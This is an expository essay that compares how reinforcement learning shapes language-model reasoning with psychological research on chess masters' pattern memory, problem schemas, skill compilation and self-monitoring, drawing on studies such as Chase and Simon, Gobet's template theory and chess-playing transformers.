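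### Learning when to check and when to go back

Two models of similar size can gain very different amounts from the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game of combining numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In a typical puzzle, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, which is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

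Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits explained Qwen's larger gains from reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on solutions that contained them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, so it was learning from the habits rather than the answers. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help.

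Checking and backtracking are general procedures that control the use of other procedures. Reinforcement learning strengthened them in models that already had them but produced little of either in the original Llama. Kim and colleagues similarly found that training on expressions of doubt helped only some models.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the effect of training without changing a base model's parameters. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 types. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that makes the base model write sentences of that type. The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined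 which direction to add.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the trained one. In the largest pair, at 32 billion parameters, steering raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained model. Steering in random directions made the two models tested perform worse. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions seems to do something different, since steering recovered only 11% of the gap for models trained that way. Yue and colleagues likewise found that such a model outperformed its base even when both were given many attempts at each problem.

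Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. But their method gives the base model substantial help, because the trained model determines when steering is applied and the researchers fitted the steering directions to the trained model's choice of tokens. On the harder mathematics tests, steering closed only about 50 to 60% of the gap between the base and trained models for the two largest of these four models.

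*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction taken from a base model caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model itself. This complicates the claim that the base model already has the behaviour. The base model represented something relevant, and further training connected it to backtracking.

### What each account can absorb

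The view that reinforcement learning only selects old procedures explains why base models catch up at large k, and why Llama improved only after it had learned to check its work. It also fits the results on combined functions and longer problems, but only if a new sequence of old steps counts as old. The Manufactoria result is harder to explain. It fits the view if the right program was always possible but too rare to appear in 128 attempts. However, a language model gives almost any text some probability, and Yue and colleagues themselves point out that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so no experiment could count against the view unless k is limited.

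The view that reinforcement learning adds procedures is compatible with the base-model comparison, because a model has little to gain on problems that pretraining covered well. The view fits less well with the results on the harder Manufactoria family and the repeating bouncing balls. Its defenders can attribute those results to too little training or poorly chosen rewards, but they would need to say in advance how much training should be enough.

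Reinforcement learning makes procedure reuse more reliable and can teach procedure composition. Of these experiments, only Manufactoria comes close to procedure construction. Kambhampati's description of training as compiling reasoning into retrieval fits the rise in pass@1 well. It fits the longer chains of functions less well, because the model had not been trained on those chains and had no finished solutions to retrieve.

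The largest models in these experiments have about 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on most leading models, because developers seldom release the version from before reinforcement learning.

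## Chunks and templates in human chess skill

Chess masters also work from a large store of learned patterns, and psychologists have argued for decades about how much of their skill it explains. In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of how players choose a move. He found that world-class players considered hardly more moves than weaker experts and did not search much deeper, but they turned to the good moves much sooner. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet reports de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

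De Groot found a much larger difference in memory. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly, while the weakest player, a good amateur, barely reached 50%.

### Five seconds at the board

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it. The table shows how much they got right on the first attempt. The puzzle positions came from master games, at moments when no pieces were being exchanged.

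| Player | Middle game (24–26 pieces) | Endgame (12–15 pieces) | Nine puzzle positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 pieces | about 8 pieces | 81% |
| Amateur | about 8 pieces | about 7 pieces | 49% |
| Beginner | about 4 pieces | about 4 pieces | 33% |

The master lost his advantage when the researchers placed the pieces on the board at random. All three players then did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master did not simply have a better memory. He also does not seem to have been remembering whole games. He recognised four of the nine puzzle positions within a second, but he recalled those hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%).

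Three players are too few to reveal a small effect. Gobet and Simon later reviewed about a dozen experiments with random positions. Masters placed 5.5 pieces on average, and the weakest players placed 2.6. Even a random board contains a few familiar groups by chance, and a player who knows more groups will find more of them.

### How pauses marked the chunks

Chase and Simon explained the master's recall by saying that he remembered pieces in chunks, familiar groups that he had stored as single units. Psychologists thought short-term memory, which holds what a person currently has in mind, had room for about seven items. A master who remembered five groups of four pieces could therefore place 20 pieces while holding only five items.

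Chase and Simon used a copying task to find where one chunk ended and the next began. The player copied a position onto an empty board while the original stayed in view, and he could look back at it as often as he liked. They assumed that he picked up one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed one another within two seconds, whereas looking back took longer. The memory task had no glances to observe, so they treated any pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks.

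They checked this rule against the chess relations between pieces. Pairs that a player placed in quick succession often defended each other, stood on neighbouring squares, or had the same colour and type. Pairs on either side of a long pause had little more in common than pairs picked at random. Across all the combinations of relations, the frequencies for long pauses correlated at 0.87 with the frequencies expected by chance, while those for short pauses correlated at −0.03. The frequencies for short pauses correlated at 0.89 with those for single glances in the copying task, so the two tasks seem to have revealed the same units.

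Of the master's 77 chunks that contained at least two pieces, 60 were stock formations (pawn chains, castled kings with their surrounding pieces, or clusters of one colour). In middle games his chunks averaged 2.5 pieces, compared with 2.1 for the amateur and 1.9 for the beginner.

However, the master also recalled more chunks per position than the other two players (7.7, against 5.7 and 5.3), although the theory had predicted about the same number for everyone. Chase and Simon suggested that he might combine chunks into larger units, or fill in some pieces from his general knowledge of where they belong. Such knowledge could help a great deal. De Groot had pointed out that people could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up the average master position.

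### Tens of thousands of patterns

The often-quoted estimate that a master knows 50,000 chunks comes from a simulation. In 1973, Simon and Gilmartin wrote a program that recalled positions by recognising stored groups of pieces. It did better than good amateurs but worse than masters. They extrapolated from its results and estimated that a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Simon and Chase compared this number with the vocabulary of a competent English speaker and thought that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years.

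The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that 2,500 chunks might be enough. He assumed that players store formations abstractly, so that one chunk covers the same formation in either colour and anywhere on the board. But moving a formation can change what it does. In an example from Gobet and Simon (1996), a knight standing with two pawns controls eight squares, but only four if the group is moved two columns to the left.

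Gobet and Simon tested Holding's idea with mirror images of real positions, swapping left with right or White with Black. Players recalled these less well than the originals, which suggests that they had stored many formations for particular squares and colours. This supports a higher estimate of how many formations players store, but it doesn't establish a specific number.

### From a chunk to a move

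In Chase and Simon's theory, recognising a chunk also helps a player choose a move, because the chunk is the "if" part of a rule whose "then" part is an action. For example, a player who notices a column without pawns might immediately think of putting a rook there. The player then pictures the position after that move, recognises chunks in it, and gets ideas for the opponent's reply. Recognition and search therefore alternate, and the player can examine a few promising lines instead of every legal one.

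A group of two or three pieces is a weak guide, though, because the same group occurs in many positions that call for different moves. Masters usually describe a position in larger terms, such as the opening it came from and the plans available to each side. The original theory did little to connect these descriptions with small chunks.

### Too many boards for short-term memory

Memory experiments revealed another weakness in chunking theory. If players hold a position in short-term memory, a second task should push it out. In 1976, Neil Charness showed players a position and waited 30 seconds before asking them to recall it, in some conditions giving them another task during the delay. Scores fell by only 6 to 8%. Even another chess task, such as naming the pieces in a different position, did not lower scores significantly.

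In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions, one after another, for five seconds each. Players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces as the number of boards increased, but strong players still recalled more pieces than the chunking theory predicted. One master then practised with more and more boards until he could reproduce nine with over 70% accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. If he had held all 160 in seven chunks, each chunk would have contained about 23 pieces.

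This master had learned a memory technique that linked the boards to the names of famous players, so his record does not represent ordinary chess memory. Without such a technique, most strong players can remember at most four or five boards, which is still more than the original theory can explain.

Some chunks in these experiments, as defined by the two-second rule, contained up to 15 pieces. Larger chunks could explain the results, but an exact arrangement of 15 pieces seldom recurs, so a master would need to know an enormous number of patterns to have a good chance of recognising one.

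### How templates work

Gobet and Simon proposed that frequently used chunks develop into templates. A template has a core of pieces that stay on the same squares in a certain type of position, and slots for details that vary, so one template can cover many positions. *In Search of Templates* (Gobet and Jackson, 2001) describes CHREST, a computer program that implements the theory.

CHREST finds patterns through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests. Each test checks a feature of the board, such as which piece stands on a particular square, and the result determines the next test. The program continues until it reaches the most detailed stored pattern that matches the board. While learning, it can add information to a stored pattern, which takes about a second of simulated time, or create a new branch, which takes about eight seconds.

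Chunks grow as CHREST works through more positions. When enough branches below a chunk test for the same type of piece, or for what stands on the same square, the program creates a slot for that detail. It can fill the slot in less than a second, much faster than it can learn a new chunk.

The Panov attack, a chess opening, can illustrate the process. Players label the columns a to h from White's left and the rows 1 to 8 from White's side. In one common position from this opening, 28 pieces remain, both kings have castled, and White has a pawn on d4 with no white pawns on the neighbouring columns. The exact tests would depend on the games the program had learned from, but the steps might be as follows.

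1. The first tests find White's king on g1 with pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A small net might stop here, with a chunk for the castled king.
2. A larger net goes on to find the white pawn on d4, a black pawn on e6 and Black's king on g8. This leads to a template whose core contains both kings, all 12 remaining pawns and three of the four knights, or 17 pieces.
3. The program fills the slots. In this type of position White's bishop may stand on c4 or d3, and here it is on d3. Black's other knight may stand on f6 or d5, and here it is on d5.
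4. Default values can supply pieces that usually haven't moved yet, such as the rooks on a1 and a8.

The player now has access to most or all of the position by keeping only the template in mind. The template can also come with a plan. In the Panov attack, for example, White typically builds an attack on the king's side and Black counterattacks in the centre. In another game from the same opening, the player fills the slots with different values but can start from the same core and plan.

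Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, recount that CHREST also predicted a small advantage for experts in recalling random positions, when most researchers believed there was none. Critics replied that ordinary random positions keep some regularities, such as having only one white king. Gobet and Waters (2003), in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, therefore randomised which pieces appeared as well as where they stood. Among 36 players, the stronger ones still recalled more. This is good evidence for a store of small patterns, because plans and strategic ideas are of little help in recalling a meaningless position.

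### Other explanations of the masters' memory

Gobet helped develop template theory, so his comparisons with its rivals are not neutral. The main alternative is the theory of long-term working memory, which Ericsson and Kintsch proposed in 1995. They argue that experts learn to store new information in long-term memory quickly, using a fixed set of cues called a retrieval structure. For chess, the cues would include a mental board with 64 squares. The theory explains why an interruption does little damage to an expert's memory of a position. It also fits an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, who dictated positions at about one piece every two seconds. Experts recalled more than 80% of the pieces in positions from real games and up to 60% in random positions.

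Ericsson and Kintsch's theory explains recall less well when players see the whole board briefly. If a master could quickly store every piece on its own square, his recall should not fall to five or six pieces when the position is random. The theory can explain this drop if experts store familiar groups instead of single pieces, but then their recall depends mostly on recognizing those groups.

When Gobet programmed a version of Ericsson and Kintsch's theory, the program recalled from 10% to 100% of a position, depending on its settings. Gobet and his co-authors conclude that no result could refute the theory, although they accept that the program may not be what Ericsson and Kintsch had in mind.

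*Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* (Lane and Chang, 2018) argues that masters also remember positions through concepts. Lane and Chang tested 79 players on memory, chess knowledge and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chess knowledge correlated with memory at 0.67. After they controlled for how much the players had played and studied, knowledge still accounted for 16% of the differences in memory, and fluid intelligence accounted for another 13%.

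The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* gives the "bad bishop" as an example of such a concept. A bishop is bad when its own side's pawns block it by standing on squares of its colour. Two positions can both contain a bad bishop even if they share no visible arrangement of pieces. A player who knows the concept can use it to organise both positions, whereas CHREST learns only from arrangements it has encountered.

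Lane and Chang's results make it unlikely that familiarity with patterns is the whole explanation. But they can't show how much concepts contribute, because when two players have equal experience, the one who learned more concepts may also have learned more templates.

### Playing with less time to search

Dennis Holding rejected chunks altogether as an explanation of chess skill. He attributed skill to search, evaluating positions and general knowledge, and thought that masters search both more and better than weaker players. De Groot's results do not rule this out, since even his weaker players were experts. Gobet's later model of chess thinking, SEARCH, also predicts that the average depth of search depends on skill, and he reports that the data fit this prediction.

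Another of Saariluoma's experiments is harder to explain with Holding's account of memory. Masters listened to moves without seeing a board and then said where the pieces stood. After 15 moves, their recall was almost perfect for both real games and games made of random legal moves. When the random moves could also break the rules, the masters recalled less than 20%. General knowledge of typical positions does not explain why they could follow random legal games. Random legal moves break up familiar groups of pieces much more slowly than illegal moves do.

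If skill came mainly from search, players should play much worse when they have little time to think. In a 1988 study, Calderwood and colleagues found only a small loss of move quality in speed chess. Two grandmasters judged the moves, but their scores did not distinguish masters from much weaker players in normal games, so the measure may have missed a real loss.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played several members of a national team at once. He usually had much less time for each move than in a normal tournament, but his results were only slightly worse. After they added four more matches, his median performance was an Elo rating of 2682, and the middle half of his performances spanned about 200 points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, so Kasparov's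 level varied considerably from match to match.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games by top grandmasters at different speeds. They used a strong chess program to count blunders, generally moves that the program rated at least one and a half pawns worse than the best available.

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
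| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without sight of the board | under 30 seconds | 7.63 |

A player who makes 40 moves per game would blunder about once in five classical games and a little more than once in four rapid games. Chabris and Hearst considered the increase substantial and took it as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet replied that a sixfold cut in thinking time had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%, which he regarded as evidence for the role of recognition.

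Neither interpretation follows from the numbers alone. The number of possible positions grows rapidly with each step ahead, so players with much less time may search only slightly less deeply. If a player considers three moves at every step, examining a sixth as many positions shortens the search by fewer than two steps. Blunders could therefore rise only slightly even if players rely heavily on search. Counting blunders also misses the small inaccuracies that decide many games between grandmasters.

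Extra time helps recognition as well as search, because a player who looks further ahead imagines more positions in which to recognise familiar patterns. Comparing fast and slow games can show how much extra thinking improves play, but it can't cleanly separate the contributions of recognition and search.

### How much recognition explains

Recognition explains most of the masters' advantage in recalling a position they have seen for a few seconds, although concepts probably contribute. It also best explains how they find promising moves so early. Charness found that strong players can sometimes choose the best move in under ten seconds with very little search. No experiment has measured what percentage of chess skill comes from recognition.

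The evidence is weaker when the player has several minutes to choose a move. In a simulation with 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's level, the SEARCH program found 62% of the moves it considered through templates, 23% through chunks and 15% through general rules of thumb. These figures come from the program's behavior and were not measured in grandmasters. They also cover only how the program found moves to consider, and it still had to follow those moves and evaluate the results.

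In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon argue that recognition could supply the mechanisms missing from Holding's account of search. Chabris and Hearst also accept that players need both recognition and search, so the remaining dispute is over how much each contributes. A template for the Panov attack can suggest an attack on Black's king, but one unusually placed defender may make the attack fail. The player has to look ahead to find that out, and the higher rate of blunders in rapid games suggests that even grandmasters miss more when they have less time to check.

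## How people turn worked examples into schemas and automatic skills

Chess players recognise arrangements of pieces they can see, but a student with a physics or algebra problem has to work out from a few sentences what kind of problem it is. Psychologists explain this skill with schemas, stored structures that sort problems by the kind of solution they need.

### Sorting problems by principle

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without a pencil. Both groups made eight to nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as rotating disks or blocks on inclined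 planes. The PhD students grouped problems that could be solved with the same physical law, even when they looked nothing alike. The PhD students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30.

One problem in a later part of the study was to find how far a spring compresses when a block falls onto it. An expert thought of conservation of energy as soon as she read that the block fell from a height, then checked that the law applied. A beginner recalled a formula for gravity, F = Mg, and one for springs, F = −kx. He noticed that both contained F and set them equal.

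A 1 kg block falls from 0.4 m above a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², conservation of energy gives 10(0.4 + x) = 50x², where x is the spring's maximum compression, so x is 0.4 m. The beginner's method of balancing the two forces gives 0.1 m, but the block is still moving at that point.

The researchers also asked two experts and two beginners to say everything they could about certain types of problem, such as those with inclined planes, and then rewrote the answers as if-then rules. The experts' rules ended in methods, such as adding up the forces, while the beginners' ended in things to find, such as the mass. An expert's schema therefore seems to contain a procedure and the conditions for using it.

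These groups were very small. Mason and Singh (*Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*) repeated the sorting task with three whole classes and got contrasting results, with beginners varying much more in skill. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (*Choosing the right solution approach*, 2011) suggest another explanation for the original result, that beginners may know the types of problem but picture the situation in too little detail to tell which type they have.

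### Working forward and backward

A car starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for 4 seconds. To find how far it goes, a student can use v = at for the speed and d = vt/2 for the distance. Working forward, the student starts with the known values and calculates v = 12 metres per second, then d = 24 metres. Working backward, the student starts with d = vt/2 because it contains the unknown d, sees that v is also unknown, and looks for another formula that gives v.

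Experts tend to work forward on such problems and beginners backward, according to research reviewed in *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981). In one study by Simon and Simon, an expert was about four times as fast as a beginner. A simulation reproduced the order in which each used the formulas, even though its expert and beginner versions had essentially the same formulas. *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) also simulated both kinds of solver, and attributed the difference to how they choose principles and how automatically they apply them. Experts go back to planning from the goal when problems get harder, so working forward is a sign that they know the type of problem rather than a better method in general.

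The psychologist John Sweller used this difference to explain why students can learn more from worked examples than from solving problems unaided. Someone working backward must track the goal, the missing values and the formulas already tried. This takes up working memory, the limited store of what a person has in mind at the moment, and leaves little of it for noticing what kind of problem it is. With a worked example, the student doesn't have to search for a solution and can attend to the steps.

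In 1985, Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who solved every practice problem with students who studied a worked example before each similar problem. The students who studied examples finished practice sooner, then solved similar test problems faster and with fewer errors. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure, so they had learned narrow schemas rather than general algebra. Later studies found that worked examples help students across mathematics and science, but experienced students can learn more by solving problems themselves.

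People may also trust an example more than the rule it is meant to illustrate. When Jo-Anne LeFevre and Peter Dixon gave people instructions and an example that contradicted each other, most followed the example.

### How a stated rule becomes a skill

John Anderson's ACT theory describes how practice turns a rule someone has read into one they apply without thinking about it. An example is the rule that you can subtract the same number from both sides of an equation, such as 5x + 21 = 91.

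At first, the student knows the rule only as a statement. She has to recall it, decide that the number to subtract is 21, and then subtract it. Anderson calls this interpretation, because the student is using a general ability to follow instructions. It is slow, and she has to keep both the rule and the equation in mind.

With practice, she compiles the statement into a direct rule of action:

IF the goal is to find x, and one side is a multiple of x plus a number n, THEN subtract n from both sides.

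This step is proceduralization. She no longer has to recall the original statement, and because n can be any number, the rule also works for 3x + 8 = 29. Compilation can also merge steps that regularly follow one another. Subtracting and then dividing might become the single rule that x = (c − b)/a for any equation of the form ax + b = c. For 5x + 21 = 91, this rule gives x = 70/5 = 14.

Further practice strengthens the rule and corrects the conditions for using it. For example, a student learns not to turn 5(x + 21) = 91 into 5x = 70.

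If a skill no longer depends on a statement, experts may find it harder to say what they did. In *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, Barr (2024) asked 30 chess players to choose moves and then describe how they had chosen them. He concluded that the more skilled players remembered less of the process. The result is tentative because the players were divided between two skill levels and three conditions.

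Practice usually brings large gains in speed at first and smaller ones later. Psychologists often describe this with a power law, such as

T = 10 N^−0.4,

where T is the time in seconds on the Nth attempt. T falls from 10 seconds on the first attempt to 4.0 on the 10th, 1.6 on the 100th and 0.63 on the 1,000th. Andrew Heathcote and colleagues later found that exponential curves fit individual learners better, and that averaging over many people can make the overall curve look like a power law.

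### Remembering the answer instead

Gordon Logan proposed a different explanation in 1988. In his instance theory, people store a separate memory each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, they start calculating while also retrieving all these memories, and they use whichever answer comes first. The more often they have solved the problem, the more likely one of the memories is to come back quickly.

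This race can produce the same power law. Suppose the chance that a single memory takes longer than time t is exp(−(t/s)ᶜ), where s and c are constants. If the memories are independent, the chance that all N take longer is exp(−N(t/s)ᶜ). This multiplies every time on the curve by N^(−1/c), so if c is 2.5, the fastest time falls as N^−0.4. We therefore can't tell from the practice curve alone whether people are calculating faster or using memory.

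Logan and Stuart Klapp tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic. People had to decide whether statements such as A + 2 = C were true. At first they counted through the alphabet, and each extra step took nearly half a second, so A + 5 took about a second and a half longer than A + 2. After 12 practice sessions, the size of the number made almost no difference to how long they took, but it mattered again when they switched to letters they hadn't practised. For people who had only memorised a few of the statements, the size of the number also stopped affecting response times, within a single session.

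If practice had mainly made counting faster, the gain should have carried over to the new letters. These people had instead moved from reusing a procedure to recalling answers. The experiment made this shift more likely, however, by repeating a small set of problems many times. Algebra students rarely see the same equation often enough to memorise its answer, so Anderson's compiled rule explains their progress better. Anderson later proposed, with Jon Fincham and Scott Douglass, that people learning a skill use both rules and remembered examples.

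Kambhampati's description of training as compiling reasoning into retrieval could fit either theory. Training resembles the learning Logan describes if the model stores solutions to particular problems, and the learning Anderson describes if it stores a rule with slots for new values.

### When people miss or misuse what they know

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how doctors could destroy a tumour with rays when rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About 30% of them found the solution on their own, and about 75% did when the experimenters told them to use the story.

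Most of the people who needed the hint already had a suitable method in memory but didn't see that it applied. Comparing two stories with the same underlying solution helped people notice the connection, probably because it let them form a schema that wasn't tied to soldiers or fortresses.

The opposite problem is using a familiar method when a simpler one would do. Abraham Luchins asked people to measure amounts of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring out enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several problems like this, most people used the same method to get 20 from jars of 23, 49 and 3, although 23 − 3 is simpler. Many then failed to get 25 from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the practised method gives 42 but 28 − 3 works.

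Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately by reusing procedures they have learned. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can change them or construct new ones when conditions change. For example, someone who understands why we carry at ten when adding can work out how to add in base 9.

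Hatano and Inagaki thought that people who perform a skill mainly for rewards tend to stick to the safe version. This sounds like what happened in the reinforcement learning runs where models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given 256 attempts. But a person may avoid experimenting for fear of failing, while the training algorithm only makes unrewarded answers less likely.

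### How closely models resemble human learners

Surface features affect both people and language models. GPT-4's failures on renamed Blocksworld problems resemble beginners' dependence on familiar objects. The models that subtracted the small kiwis resemble Luchins's participants, who applied a practised operation without checking whether it was needed. Savelsbergh and colleagues' explanation may also apply to models, which might know a method but fail to match the problem to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only slightly fewer planning tasks after renaming, so dependence on surface features varies among models as it does among people.

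It is less clear that models have schemas as physicists do. The same training documents influenced Command R's answers to different slope questions, but this does not show that the model represents those questions as one type. A more direct test would examine whether its internal states group problems by solution method even when the problems differ in wording and objects.

Language models get far more practice than people do. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 50,000 years to get through the three trillion tokens of Dolma. A model can also improve from a few worked examples in its prompt, as GPT-4 did with addition in base 9. Its parameters do not change, so the improvement lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. This isn't proceduralization, although it looks like learning from a textbook.

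"Automatic" also means something different for a model. Practice makes a person answer faster, but a standard language model given a prompt of the same length does about the same amount of computation per token before and after training. It becomes faster at a task only if it learns to write fewer steps. Logan's theory doesn't fit how models learn very well, because in his theory people store a separate memory of each occasion, whereas training adjusts parameters that many examples share.

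Working memory is another weak parallel between people and models. A memory task slows people down the first time they solve a puzzle, but not the second. Sweller's explanation of why worked examples help depends on this kind of limit. A model can refer back to any token in its context, although it may use those tokens badly, and its chain of thought works more like a student's notes on paper. A closer parallel is the limit on how many calculations a model can carry out in sequence before writing the next token.

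### Monitoring in people's and models' reasoning

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared how people and models keep track of their own reasoning. They collected 54 recordings of 18 people thinking aloud and 192,709 reasoning traces from 18 models. They labelled the traces for 28 features, including checking a step, changing strategy and recognising the limits of one's knowledge (which they call self-awareness).

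GPT-4.1 labelled most of the model traces, but the direct comparison with people used only 30 traces that human annotators labelled. Self-awareness was strongly present in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the model traces. For abstraction, which means drawing a general principle from particular cases, the figures were 54% and 36%.

One problem was whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A participant explained in 166 tokens that they can't, because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. DeepSeek-R1's trace ran to 7,632 tokens, returned repeatedly to the colours of the corners, and at one point included the false claim that the two colours were still balanced. The participant went straight to the useful principle, but may have remembered it, since the puzzle is famous. On a question about healthcare policy,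 the human trace was longer, at 2,071 tokens against R1's 747, but that participant had searched the web, as participants were allowed to do.

These differences don't show that models monitor themselves less. People say aloud only part of what they think, and a skilled person may say less about routine checks. In Simon and Simon's physics study, the beginner made about five comments per problem about how the work was going, and the expert made one. Counting those comments would have suggested that the beginner had better control. A model's trace may also leave out part of what happens in the network, or misdescribe it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition.

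More signs of self-awareness wouldn't necessarily make a model more accurate. On algorithmic problems, Kargupta and colleagues found that self-awareness and backtracking were associated with wrong answers. This may be because models express doubt more often when their reasoning is already going wrong. The annotators noticed that models often checked a claim, moved on, and then checked it again without using what they had found.

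Matching a problem to knowledge of its field, which is close to what Chi's experts did, appeared in only 20.2% of traces but had a fairly strong association with success, at 0.234. Logical coherence appeared in 91% of traces and scored 0.091. A feature this common could never score highly, because the score depends on how much more common the feature is in successful traces than in all traces, and here the difference can be at most about 10%. The researchers nevertheless interpret the low score as a sign that models attempt coherent reasoning but do it badly.

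The researchers then used the patterns found in successful traces to write prompts instructing models how to organise their reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by 22.5% relative to its starting level, but the accuracy of DeepScaleR, a much smaller model, fell by 52.6%. The average gain over 15 models was only 2%, excluding design problems, on which every model scored zero with the prompts.

For the models that improved, the prompt may have worked like Gick and Holyoak's hint, by leading them to use something they already had. Gick and Holyoak knew what their participants had in memory because they had supplied the story, but Kargupta and colleagues can't tell whether their prompts brought out a general ability or helped the models retrieve a reasoning pattern from training.

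## What chess-playing models show about the comparison with experts

Chess is useful for comparing models with experts because it provides two measurements that most reasoning tasks lack. Game databases record how often each position has occurred, so researchers can estimate how familiar it is without seeing a model's training data. Chess engines, which play far better than any person, can score every move.

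A common score is average centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, define the loss from a move as

min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000),

where the engine values the position for the player who is moving. If White is ahead by 80 centipawns and makes a move that cuts the lead to 30, the loss is 50. A loss below 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss far above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as 1,000. The average over many positions measures how well a player chooses moves.

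### Networks trained only on chess

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on chess positions that the engine Stockfish had evaluated. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, report that such networks reached grandmaster level without explicit search. But the training data contained the results of search, because Stockfish had spent about a second and a half on each position.

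The networks may also do some looking ahead internally. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) cites a 2024 study of Leela, another chess network, by Jenner and colleagues. The study found that Leela's internal states encode tactical continuations as well as the current pieces and legal moves.

Mészáros and colleagues tested how well a network of this kind can apply the rules to boards unlike any in its training. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on Ruoss and colleagues' data, from 10 million online games, after removing two types of position. In one, a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, which can happen when pawns reach the far side and become queens. In the other, a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network had to produce a move without a list of legal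 ones.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Two kings with many white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The four illegal moves in the puzzles all involved a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to shield its king. The network handled pins correctly in the other 338 puzzles that had them, which is good evidence that it combines procedures. It had to combine how each piece moves with which lines are blocked and whether the king is safe, in arrangements missing from its training.

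The network's ability to choose strong moves carried over less well. The low match rate for shuffled starting positions exaggerates the problem, because many opening moves are about equally good. But on boards crowded with knights and rooks, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten choices only 13.8% of the time.

The network also played full games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Its ratings in the two games were almost the same on the website Lichess, where it played people and programs. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling hurts human opponents too, because they rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any position.

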